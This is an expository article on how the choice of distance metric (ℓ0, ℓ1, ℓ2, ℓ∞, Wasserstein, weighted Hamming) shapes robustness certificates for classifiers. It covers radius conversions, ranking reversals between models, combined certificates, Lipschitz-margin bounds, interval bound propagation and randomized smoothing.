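# How Safety Guarantees Depend on the Choice of Distance Metric

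## How a distance enters a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a proven statement that some kind of failure will not happen under stated conditions. Engineers can rarely prove that a system behaves well on every possible input, so they usually prove that it behaves well in a case they have examined and will continue to do so as long as nothing changes too much. To set a numerical limit on change, they need a distance, which is any rule for measuring how far apart two things are.

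Written out, the common form of these guarantees is:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, property P holds.

Here x is an examined case, such as a photograph, x′ is a changed version of it, d is the distance, and ε (epsilon) is the radius, the largest change the guarantee covers. For image classifiers, P is usually the property that the prediction stays the same. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call a classifier F "ε-locally robust" at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within ε of x. A proof that this holds at a particular x is a robustness certificate.

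Someone must choose the distance d, the radius ε and the property P before the proof can start. The proof shows that P holds given d and ε, but it doesn't justify any of the three choices. Whether d measures the kind of change that matters depends on facts about the world, which can't be established by checking the proof.

The property F(x′) = F(x) requires a constant answer, which need not be correct. A classifier that labels a cat "dog" satisfies it by giving every nearby image the same label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, counts a model as robust on an image only if it gives the correct class for every allowed change. Getting from a constant answer to a correct one requires an assumption about true labels, the labels that a competent human would give. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's certified accuracy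 is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, assuming that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input and that natural inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. Both assumptions use the same distance d as the certificate, so d determines both the region the proof covers and the region in which the true label is assumed not to change.

The radius matters about as much as the distance. Together they make up the threat model, the set of changes that a guarantee covers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) finds that 12 of 22 papers from three large machine-learning conferences give results for only one radius, although a slightly larger or smaller radius can change which of two models looks more robust. One way to avoid this problem is to fix no radius in advance and instead consider the distance from each input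 to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this distance the local robust radius, and a certification method proves a lower bound on it. Users still have to decide how large a radius is large enough, and the radius still depends on the choice of d.

In the general form, x does not have to be an image. It can be a probability distribution, with a distance that measures how far the cases a system handles in use have drifted from its training data. Designers also use distances between states of the world, such as the number of objects in a room that a robot has displaced, to penalize an agent for side effects. Policies are the rules by which an agent picks its actions, and two policies are far apart when they give very different probabilities to the same actions. For agents, the distance often appears in a penalty, which discourages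 large departures without ruling them out.

### Metrics, norms, balls and Lipschitz constants

A metric is a distance with three further properties. It is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x); it is zero only between identical things; and it obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Many useful distances are not metrics. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, generally changes when the two distributions are swapped.

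To a classifier an image is a long list of numbers, and the change from x to x′ is another list, v = x′ − x. A norm measures the size of such a list, and the norm of the difference is a metric. Most work on robustness uses the ℓp family:

‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Four members come up again and again:

- ℓ0, the number of entries of v that are not zero
- ℓ1, the sum |v₁| + … + |vₙ|
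- ℓ2, ordinary length, √(v₁² + … + vₙ²)
- ℓ∞, the largest single entry, max(|v₁|, …, |vₙ|), which is what the formula tends to as p grows

ℓ0 is in the family by courtesy. Doubling every entry of v leaves the count where it was, and a true norm would double, though the count still gives a perfectly good metric. Even here there are conventions to watch. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count changed pixels under ℓ0, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all move counts once.

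The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. When x has only three coordinates, the ℓ2 ball is round, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron with its corners on the axes through x.

The last definition is the Lipschitz constant of a function f, the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′. It is the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs, and it makes guarantees easy to derive. Suppose that at x a classifier scores the correct class above a rival by a margin m, and that this margin, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L. A change of size ε can shrink the margin by at most Lε, so if m > Lε the correct class still scores higher. Zhao concludes that if the same holds for every rival class, the prediction is safe throughout the ball.

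But the Lipschitz constant L depends on the distance as well as the function. For example, the average brightness of an image made of 3,072 numbers has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under ℓ∞, about 0.018 (1/√3,072) under ℓ2, and about 0.0003 (1/3,072) under ℓ1. A small Lipschitz constant therefore can't be interpreted unless the paper names the distance. If the function's output is also a list of numbers, the constant depends on the distance used for outputs too.

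### Two changes to one image

The number 3,072 comes from a standard case, a 32-by-32-pixel colour image with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of such images. We can compare two changes to one of these images. Change A moves every value up or down by 8/255, and change B moves a single value by 1, its full range.

| Distance | Change A | Change B | Smaller change |
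|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (values changed) | 3,072 | 1 | B |
| ℓ1 | 96 | 1 | B |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1 | B |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 | A |

The largest entry in change A is 8/255, or about 0.031. Its ℓ2 norm is that number times √3,072, and its ℓ1 norm is that number times 3,072. A change of 1 to a single value has size 1 under every norm in the table.

Which change is smaller depends on the distance metric. Under ℓ∞, change B is about 32 times the size of change A, but under ℓ1, A is about 96 times the size of B. A certificate for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 only just covers A and guarantees nothing about B, while one for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 covers B and guarantees nothing about A.

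These are close to the settings people use. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues fix the radius at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and at 0.5 for ℓ2. Change A is inside the ℓ∞ ball and well outside the ℓ2 ball, and the reverse is true of changing one value by 0.4. Neither ball contains the other, so a model could make no errors on one leaderboard and still fail on an image that only the other covers.

None of these norms measures what a change looks like. If every value in change A goes up, the picture gets slightly brighter, and if an attacker picks the directions, it gets a faint grain, but all four numbers are the same in both cases. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) criticizes ℓ∞ for a related reason, which is that it gives the same size to a change of ε in one corner pixel and a change of ε across the whole image. Pixel position has no effect either, so scrambling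 the pixels of two images in the same way leaves every ℓp distance between them unchanged.

Sliding a picture sideways can be a large change under one distance and a small change under another. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) illustrates this with a six-pixel image altered in two ways. Under ℓ∞, moving the image's contents one pixel to the right is a maximal change, because the affected pixels flip completely, while greying all the pixels a little is a small change. The Wasserstein distance for images measures how much brightness has to move and how far. Under it, the shift is a smaller change than the greying, which moves brightness halfway across the picture.

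### How the ℓp ball became the default

The habit of measuring image changes this way grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change under ℓ2 that would produce it. In one set of their pictures, the network AlexNet labels every altered image an ostrich, though a human viewer can hardly tell the altered images from the originals. They reasoned that a change too small for people to see does not alter what is in the picture, so it should not alter the classification either. They used the norm to find such changes and did not derive a radius below which a change was sure to be harmless.

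*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) pointed out that gap and asked how to choose a norm and radius so that every image in the ball keeps the original image's class. It compared perturbations with the average ℓ2 change that turns a training image into one of the opposite class, which at least ties "small" to the task.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for ℓ∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not react to a change if every entry of it is below that precision. This argument derives both the distance and the radius from a fact about the recording equipment. ℓ∞ also suits the weakness they had found. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by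 ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

This argument only justifies a radius of up to about 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius matching the smallest bit of the encoding for large photographs, but they used 0.25 for handwritten digits, about 64 times the 8-bit step. They justified the larger radius on the grounds that the digit images are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them after the change.

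Researchers then adopted the practice faster than they justified it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), whose training method became a standard defence, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. They took the ℓ∞ ball from earlier work as a natural notion and left better ones to future research. Their radii were 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, according to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018). By 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues could cite well over fifty defence papers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Nearly all of these papers let the attacker start from a random natural image and change it within an ℓp ball. In November 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* still defined an adversarial change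 by an ℓp ball of radius ε.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a small distance is a good proxy for an imperceptible change, and also that attackers need imperceptible changes in the first place. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need such changes and found no compelling case. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match want to evade copyright detection, but their viewers will tolerate obvious cropping.

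### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Critics often call the choice of distance arbitrary. The word covers three different complaints.

Researchers sometimes choose a distance by convention. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures what people see as similar, decline to say which is best, and adopt three norms because earlier papers used them. Croce and colleagues start with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because these are the most studied, and take their radii from the literature, where they were meant to keep the true label unchanged. Using the same distance makes defences easier to compare, but agreement among researchers is not evidence that the distance measures the right thing.

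Sometimes the choice of distance depends on what can be computed. The usual attack takes a step that raises the model's error, then projects back by replacing the result with the nearest point inside the allowed ball. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value, and for ℓ2, shortening the change until it fits. Wong and colleagues note that even computing the Wasserstein distance requires solving an optimization problem, and they had to devise an approximate projection before they could attack a model. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a neural network's estimate of perceptual distance because nobody can compute the true distance efficiently. Mangal and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning has no formal definition that a certificate could use. They add that if a second network is used to measure similarity, an attacker may fool both networks at once.

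Sometimes the evidence counts against particular distances without showing which one to use. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests values of p between 1 and 2 and measures how sparse and how smooth the resulting changes are, since both qualities affect how visible the changes are. Neither p = 1 nor p = 2 is best, and the best value varies with the model and the dataset. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that no single ℓp norm accounts for all human judgements of similarity.

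These complaints have different remedies. An argument can replace a convention, and a better algorithm can overcome a computational obstacle. When the evidence underdetermines the choice, someone has to gather new evidence or say more exactly what the guarantee is for, because faster computers will not help. Several complaints can apply to the same radius. For example, 8/255 is a convention, it belongs to a norm with an easy projection, and it is eight times the step that the 8-bit argument supports.

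Sometimes the application guides the choice of distance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest ℓ0 for yes-or-no features, where the natural measure of a change is how many features the attacker flips. They also observe that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker needs only a program that still does its damage.

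They also offer the best-known defence of ℓp balls for images. They grant that robustness inside such a ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but think that a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That is a good reason to use ℓp balls for tests, but a much weaker reason to use them for certificates, whose users want to rely on a pass.

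## What carries over when the distance is changed

A certificate that uses one distance can still be useful to someone who cares about another. The proof covers a fixed set of inputs, and it stays valid for those inputs under any distance. The guarantee under the new distance therefore depends on the size of the largest ball in that distance that fits inside the set.

For ℓp norms, a standard pair of inequalities gives the answer. For any list v of d numbers, and any p ≤ q,

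‖v‖q ≤ ‖v‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖v‖q

where 1/∞ counts as 0. The left half means that a change never gets bigger when p goes up. The right half limits how much smaller it can get. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, point out that the inequalities between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are tight, which means that some change reaches each limit. Change B in the last section, to a single value, has the same size under all three, and change A, which moves every value equally, shrinks by the full factor.

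All norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent in this sense, so a sequence that converges under one norm converges under all of them, and a function that is continuous under one is continuous under all. But the factor d^(1/p − 1/q) depends on the number of dimensions, d, and can be large for images because they have many dimensions.

### Converting a radius

A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also covers any change whose largest entry, in absolute value, is at most 0.5/√d. With p = 2 and q = ∞, the right half of the inequality becomes ‖v‖2 ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞, so such a change has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5. The table gives this conversion and three others for a 32×32 colour image (3,072 values) and a 224×224 one (150,528 values).

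| Proved | Follows for | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ1 radius 2 | ℓ∞ | 0.17/255 | 0.003/255 |
| ℓ1 radius 2 | ℓ2 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | ℓ2 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

On the small image, the ℓ2 certificate gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, a bit over a quarter of the usual 8/255. On the large image, it gives a radius of a third of one 8-bit step, so the converted guarantee is correct but covers no 8-bit image other than the original. To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 on the small image and about 12.2 on the large one.

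An ℓ∞ guarantee carries over to ℓ2 at the same numerical radius, regardless of dimension. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that a model robust under ℓ∞ is robust under every other ℓp norm too. That is right if the radius stays numerically the same, but the radii used in practice usually differ. The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is about 16 times what an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 provides. Raising the ℓ∞ radius to 0.5 would not work, because every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the same flat grey image, so all images certified at that radius would need the same label.

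Conversion works much better when there are few dimensions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies language models that sort network traffic into attacks and normal use. The certificates are in ℓ2, while the attacker's limit is an ℓ∞ change of 0.05. An attacker can directly control only 14 to 27 of the traffic features, depending on the dataset, so √d is about 4 to 5. An ℓ2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26 therefore covers every change within that limit. On the dataset with 14 controllable features, the better of two models was correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 on 76% of test samples, and at the full radius of 0.19 on 69.4%.

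The d in the formula is the number of values an attacker can change, which may be far smaller than the number of values in the input. The two numbers are equal if the attacker can edit any pixel of a photograph.

### Four grades of survival

The ℓp norms are a friendly case, since there is always some conversion factor. For distances in general, it helps to separate four outcomes.

Some claims, such as a model's ordinary accuracy, hold under every metric. Göpfert and colleagues note that at radius zero the error under attack is the usual test error, whatever the norm, because the ball contains only the original input. A claim about every possible input also holds under every metric, because it involves no radius. A change of units also preserves a guarantee, although it can look like a real change. Replacing ℓ2 with root-mean-square error divides every radius by √d, but each ball still contains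 the same inputs.

Other claims survive up to a constant. This happens when two distances d₁ and d₂ are bi-Lipschitz equivalent, meaning that there are positive constants c and C with

c · d₁(x, y) ≤ d₂(x, y) ≤ C · d₁(x, y) for all x and y.

A certificate of radius r under d₁ then gives one of radius c·r under d₂, and a function with Lipschitz constant L under d₁ has a constant of at most L/c under d₂. Every step of the proof still works, but the bounds are weaker by an amount that depends on the ratio C/c, which is √d for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For example, converting the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to ℓ∞ and back on a 3,072-value image leaves an ℓ2 radius of 0.009, even though the model hasn't changed.

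Topological equivalence is a weaker relation, which preserves only the claim that some positive safe radius exists around each certified input. Two distances are topologically equivalent if points that approach an input under one also approach it under the other. For inputs that are single numbers, d₁ = |x − y| and d₂ = |x³ − y³| are related in this way, but no fixed factor converts a radius under one into a radius under the other. A d₁ radius of 0.1 becomes a d₂ radius of 0.001 around the input 0, and about 29.7 around the input 10. An engineer who knows only that two distances are topologically equivalent therefore can't say how large the safe radius is under the new distance.

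A guarantee that some small ball around x gets the same label as x is very weak. Such a ball exists whenever a network's scores are continuous and one class scores strictly highest at x. Practically every image classifier meets these conditions, including the ones that adversarial examples fool.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, use topology to compare the distance computed from a classifier's own features with the distance computed from the features a human judge relies on. They derive conditions for robustness from how the two distances are related. They conclude that a single unnecessary feature can be enough to spoil a classifier's robustness. If the classifier reacts to something the judge ignores, it can place two inputs far apart even though they are identical to the judge.

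In that case, no positive radius under the judge's distance keeps the classifier's answer fixed. A guarantee can also be lost entirely when switching between ordinary distances. Suppose a certificate covers any change to at most ten of an image's 3,072 values (an ℓ0 radius of 10). If values can vary continuously, every ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball around the image, however small, contains images in which all the values have changed slightly, which the certificate doesn't cover.

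The reverse conversion, from ℓ2 distance to the number of changed values, works in a limited way. No value can move by more than 1, so changing k values produces an ℓ2 change of at most √k. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 2 therefore covers any change to up to four values. A guarantee can carry over in one direction only, which is also common among distances between probability distributions.

### Rankings can reverse

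Even when a guarantee carries over up to a constant, comparisons between models may not, because the constant is a worst case and the guarantee weakens by different amounts for different models.

Linear classifiers show this most simply. Such a model computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and its prediction depends on the sign. The ℓp distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

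The norm in the denominator, called the dual norm, depends on the attacker's best strategy. Under ℓ∞ the attacker changes every value at once, so all the weights count and the dual norm is ℓ1. Under ℓ1 the attacker puts the whole change into the value with the largest weight, so the dual norm is ℓ∞. Under ℓ2 the dual norm is also ℓ2.

Now put an input at the origin of a plane, with coordinates v₁ and v₂. Model A changes its prediction on the line v₁ = 1, and model B changes its prediction on the line v₁ + v₂ = 1.6. These are their exact safe radii:

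| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 1.13 | 0.8 |

Model B is more robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2, and model A is more robust under ℓ∞. Model A relies on one coordinate, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the other. Model B adds up both coordinates, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full amount. With d coordinates, the robust radius of a model like B shrinks by a factor of √d from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, while that of a model like A stays the same.

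Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for any one linear model, changing the norm multiplies the safe radius of every input by the same factor, so the inputs stay in the same order from most to least vulnerable. With curved boundaries, this order can change. In their example, the boundary is a parabola and every data point is at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. All the points become vulnerable at the same perturbation size under ℓ2, but under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ some become vulnerable at much smaller sizes than others.

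Reversals also occur among real models. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* reports attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained for robustness under ℓ2 and the other for robustness under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. The ℓ2-trained network did better at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and the other did better at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, so each did better under a norm that its training had not directly targeted. Both radii are typical of the literature. The results are estimates of robustness, not certificates, because attacks can miss errors.

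Better training cannot always produce a model that comes first under every norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers two classes that lie on concentric spheres. Under ℓ2, the safest boundary is the sphere halfway between them. Under ℓ∞, the safest boundary comes very close to the inner sphere near its poles. An ℓ∞ ball resting on the inner sphere's north pole is a cube whose corners stick out a long way in high dimensions, so they hit the outer sphere while the cube is still small. With radii of 1 and 3 and 3,072 coordinates, the paper's formula puts the ℓ∞ boundary only 0.05 from the pole, while the halfway sphere is 1 away. In general, the loss is of order √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

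Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use their theorem to defend the training method of Mądry and colleagues. Other researchers had found that a classifier trained this way for ℓ∞ robustness fell to 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, and said that it had overfitted to ℓ∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the classifier did what it was trained to do, and that the best boundary for ℓ∞ is a poor one for ℓ2. They prove that the best boundaries differ for a constructed example, and expect them to differ in most practical cases too.

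### Combining two certificates

If one certificate converts badly, a second may help. Suppose a model has certificates for an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball around the same input, and neither ball contains the other. The ℓ1 ball extends farther along the axes and the ℓ∞ ball extends farther along the diagonals, so each covers changes that the other misses.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out exactly what follows for the norms in between. If the radii are ε₁ and ε∞, the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the union of the two has radius

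(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

This holds for any classifier, but the improvement is disappointingly small. With ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.037, compared with 0.036 from the ℓ1 certificate alone.

The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is much larger if the classifier is affine, meaning that its scores are linear functions plus constants. Each region that such a classifier assigns to one class is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If both balls get the same label, then so does their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them both. The hull fills in the gaps between the spikes and the corners, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside it has a radius of about √(ε₁ε∞), which doesn't depend on the dimension. In the CIFAR-10 example, this radius is 0.125, more than three times the radius from the union.

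Neural networks are not affine, but many are piecewise affine. A network built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, divides the input space into polytopes and computes a single affine function on each. Such a network can have both certificates and still be unsafe at some points in the hull.

In two dimensions, let ε₁ = 1.5 and ε∞ = 1. The union of the two balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.12, and their convex hull contains one of radius 1.34. The point (1.2, 0.4) is in the hull, at an ℓ2 distance of 1.26 from the centre, but outside both original balls. A ReLU network can misclassify a small region around that point while both certificates remain correct.

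Croce and Hein require that the input is correctly classified and that both balls lie inside the one polytope around it, without crossing a decision boundary there. The network is affine within that polytope, so the hull argument applies. If a certificate comes from a method that extends beyond the polytope, only the weaker result for the union is available.

Their training method therefore tries to push both the walls of the polytope and the decision boundaries away from each training image. On CIFAR-10, they proved that the resulting network's error was at most 64.6% against an attacker who could make any change within the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. For nearly all the networks they trained in other ways, including ones trained for provable robustness under a single norm, the best provable bound was at or close to 100%, which guarantees little or nothing.

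Those networks were not necessarily easier to fool. One of them, trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness, made errors on 51.9% of images under the strongest attacks Croce and Hein tried, compared with 63.8% for their own network, so it may well have been more robust, though nobody could prove it. Later work such as *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) also trains networks for certificates under several norms at once.

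### Choosing the distance after training

All of this assumes that the developer knows which distances matter before training the model. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) construct a task for which there is a robust small model for any one distance known in advance, but no small model is robust if an adversary picks the distance after training.

Their distances are weighted Hamming metrics. The ordinary Hamming metric counts how many features of an input have changed, and the weighted version gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the changed ones. The weights of the features an attacker changes must total less than 1. Some of the n features are protected with a weight of 1, so the attacker can't change them. The rest have a weight of 1/n each, so the attacker can change all of them at once. Each choice of protected features gives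 a different metric.

A simplified version of the task has three features. Every input belongs to class 0 or class 1, and each feature is an encryption of the class under a different secret key. Anyone with one of the keys can decrypt the matching feature and learn the class. The metric protects two of the three features.

Each input has three features that encrypt its class under different keys, and each metric in the family protects two of them. If the developer knows which two, the model needs only one key, for a protected feature. A model with all three keys is robust under every metric in the family, because it can decrypt all three features and take a majority vote, and the attacker can corrupt only one vote. But if the model has room for only one key and the developer doesn't know the metric, the attacker can find out which key the model uses by altering the features one at a time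 and seeing which alteration changes the answer. The attacker then picks a metric that leaves that feature unprotected and replaces the feature with an encryption of the wrong class.

With only three keys, a developer would store them all. The full construction uses n features and very long random keys of ℓ bits each, so storing every key takes a large model. A model of about ℓ bits is enough for a known metric, and n·ℓ bits are enough for every metric that protects more than half of the features. Below n·ℓ/2 bits, an efficient adversary can find a metric under which the model fails. The proof shows that if a model depended on more features than it had room to store keys for, one could extract all those keys from it, which is impossible because random strings can't be compressed. The proof also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

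In their illustration, n is about 10⁴ and ℓ is 10¹⁰. A model of size 10¹⁰ suffices if the metric is known, but they state that no model smaller than 2.5·10¹² is robust if an adversary chooses the metric later. The 2.5·10¹² seems to be a slip, since their listed parameters give 2.5·10¹³. Either way, not knowing the metric makes the required model hundreds or thousands of times larger.

The size limit is essential. Without it, a developer could store all the training data in the "model", wait until somebody announced the metric, and do the training then.

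All the metrics in this family are bi-Lipschitz equivalent, because no two of them differ by more than a factor of n. But a guarantee converted from one metric to another covers only distances of less than 1/n, and changing even one feature moves the input by at least 1/n. The converted ball therefore contains only the original input, as with the 224×224 image, so the conversion doesn't help the developer.

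The theorem has few direct implications for natural tasks. It proves that a task with this property exists, but the task is deliberately strange. Each feature is useless without its own key, and learning to read one feature doesn't help in reading the next. The features of a photograph overlap a great deal, and a model that recognizes a cat's ears has probably learned something useful about its face. The theorem also lets an adversary inspect the finished model and then choose the worst metric for it, whereas a distance that matches human perception isn't chosen to defeat a particular model. This adversary is more like a real attacker who can choose among several kinds of change, such as cropping, rotating or adding noise.

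Other evidence linking network size to robustness also doesn't rely on cryptography. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how large a ReLU network must be to memorize any set of N labelled points and give the same label throughout a ball around each one. They express the ball's radius as a fraction ρ of the largest possible radius, which is half the distance between the closest points with different labels. When ρ is very small, a robust network needs to be essentially no larger than one that only memorizes the points. As ρ grows, the network must grow too, and the known size requirement depends on the norm. For ρ = 0.6 under ℓ2, some datasets with more than d points in d dimensions require at least 0.36·d units in the first layer. The corresponding bound under ℓ∞ is d units. These bounds are also for worst-case datasets, so a natural dataset may need far fewer units.

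Robust learning is sometimes possible without a formula for the distance, if the developer has access to an attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learners that have no description of the allowed changes but can query a perfect attacker, which finds an allowed change that fools the current model whenever one exists. In this setting, robust learning is possible exactly when the class of models is online learnable, which roughly means that a learner that sees examples one at a time can keep its total number of mistakes below a fixed limit. The result requires an attacker that never misses such a change, and somebody still has to decide which changes the attacker may use.

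## Robustness certificates for images and the norms they use

In research on image classifiers, the proof method often determines which changes to an image a certificate covers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) certifies CIFAR-10 classifiers in two ways. It uses ℓ∞ with a target radius of 8/255 for classifiers trained by pushing intervals through the network, and ℓ2 with a radius of 0.25 for classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an image. The images and task are the same, so the difference in norm comes from the mathematics of the certificates.

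### Lipschitz margins

The margin argument from the first section needs a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the top two scores. In practice, engineers usually know a constant for the whole list of scores, and converting it into one for the gap brings in a factor that depends on the norm. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

(top score − runner-up score) / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

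Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores, with inputs and outputs both measured in ℓp. The factor 2^(1/q) is the dual norm of (1, −1), the coefficients used to subtract one score from the other. It equals 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, the top score can fall by the most the bound allows while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the gap can shrink by twice that amount.

The norm has a much larger effect through L. The simplest bound on L multiplies the constants of the network's layers. For a linear layer under ℓ2, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most that the layer can stretch an input's ordinary length. Under ℓ∞, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the product as quick to compute but typically loose. This looseness arises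 because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

Designers can avoid much of this looseness by using orthogonal matrices as layers. These matrices preserve every ℓ2 length, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. This only works for ℓ2. For example, rotating the plane by 45° counterclockwise moves (1, 1) to (0, √2), which increases its ℓ∞ size from 1 to about 1.41. In d dimensions, an orthogonal matrix can multiply the ℓ∞ size by up to √d. The only square matrices that preserve every ℓ∞ size are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs, so a layer restricted to them could learn very little.

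In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks of up to two billion parameters around orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances. The choice of ℓ2 also affects how the networks combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all ℓ2 distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image, and flips its sign if the entry is −1, so they replace convolutions with shifts.

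Transformers are harder to certify this way because their standard attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant. A modified layer that compares tokens by ℓ2 distance has one. According to Luo and colleagues, the known bound on this constant grows as √n · log n under ℓ2 but only as log n under ℓ∞, where n is the number of tokens.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for every pixel value, from ε below the original to ε above it. Together these ranges describe an ℓ∞ ball exactly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains how the method passes the upper and lower limits through the network one layer at a time, until every class score has a range. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the prediction stays correct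 throughout the ball.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for passing a box through a linear layer with weights W. The centre x₀ moves to Wx₀, and the new ranges extend |W|ε to either side, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Each output's range therefore extends to either side by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its row of weights, and ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞. For an ℓ2 ball, the first layer could use the ℓ2 norm of each row instead, but the method then keeps only a separate range for each output, so later layers still work with boxes.

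These boxes are usually too big. Suppose that two inputs can each move by 0.1, and that a layer outputs their sum and their difference. Each output can then move by 0.2. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the result is twice the first input and can move by at most 0.2. IBP tracks only the two separate ranges, so it allows for a movement of 0.4. Errors like this build up over many layers.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large networks. Tighter approximations than boxes exist, but Melis and colleagues report that networks trained on tighter linear bounds consistently do worse than networks trained on boxes. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize. The best recent methods combine the box bound, which overestimates the worst-case error, with adversarial attacks,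 which underestimate it. The method of Melis and colleagues also trains the network to imitate a second network that already resists attacks well. They consider only ℓ∞, as is standard in this kind of training.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't need to know the weights. To certify an image x:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of x, and classify the result. Repeat this thousands of times.
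2. Take the class with the most votes as the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Use the counts to find a lower bound pA on the probability of the winning class and an upper bound pB on that of the runner-up.
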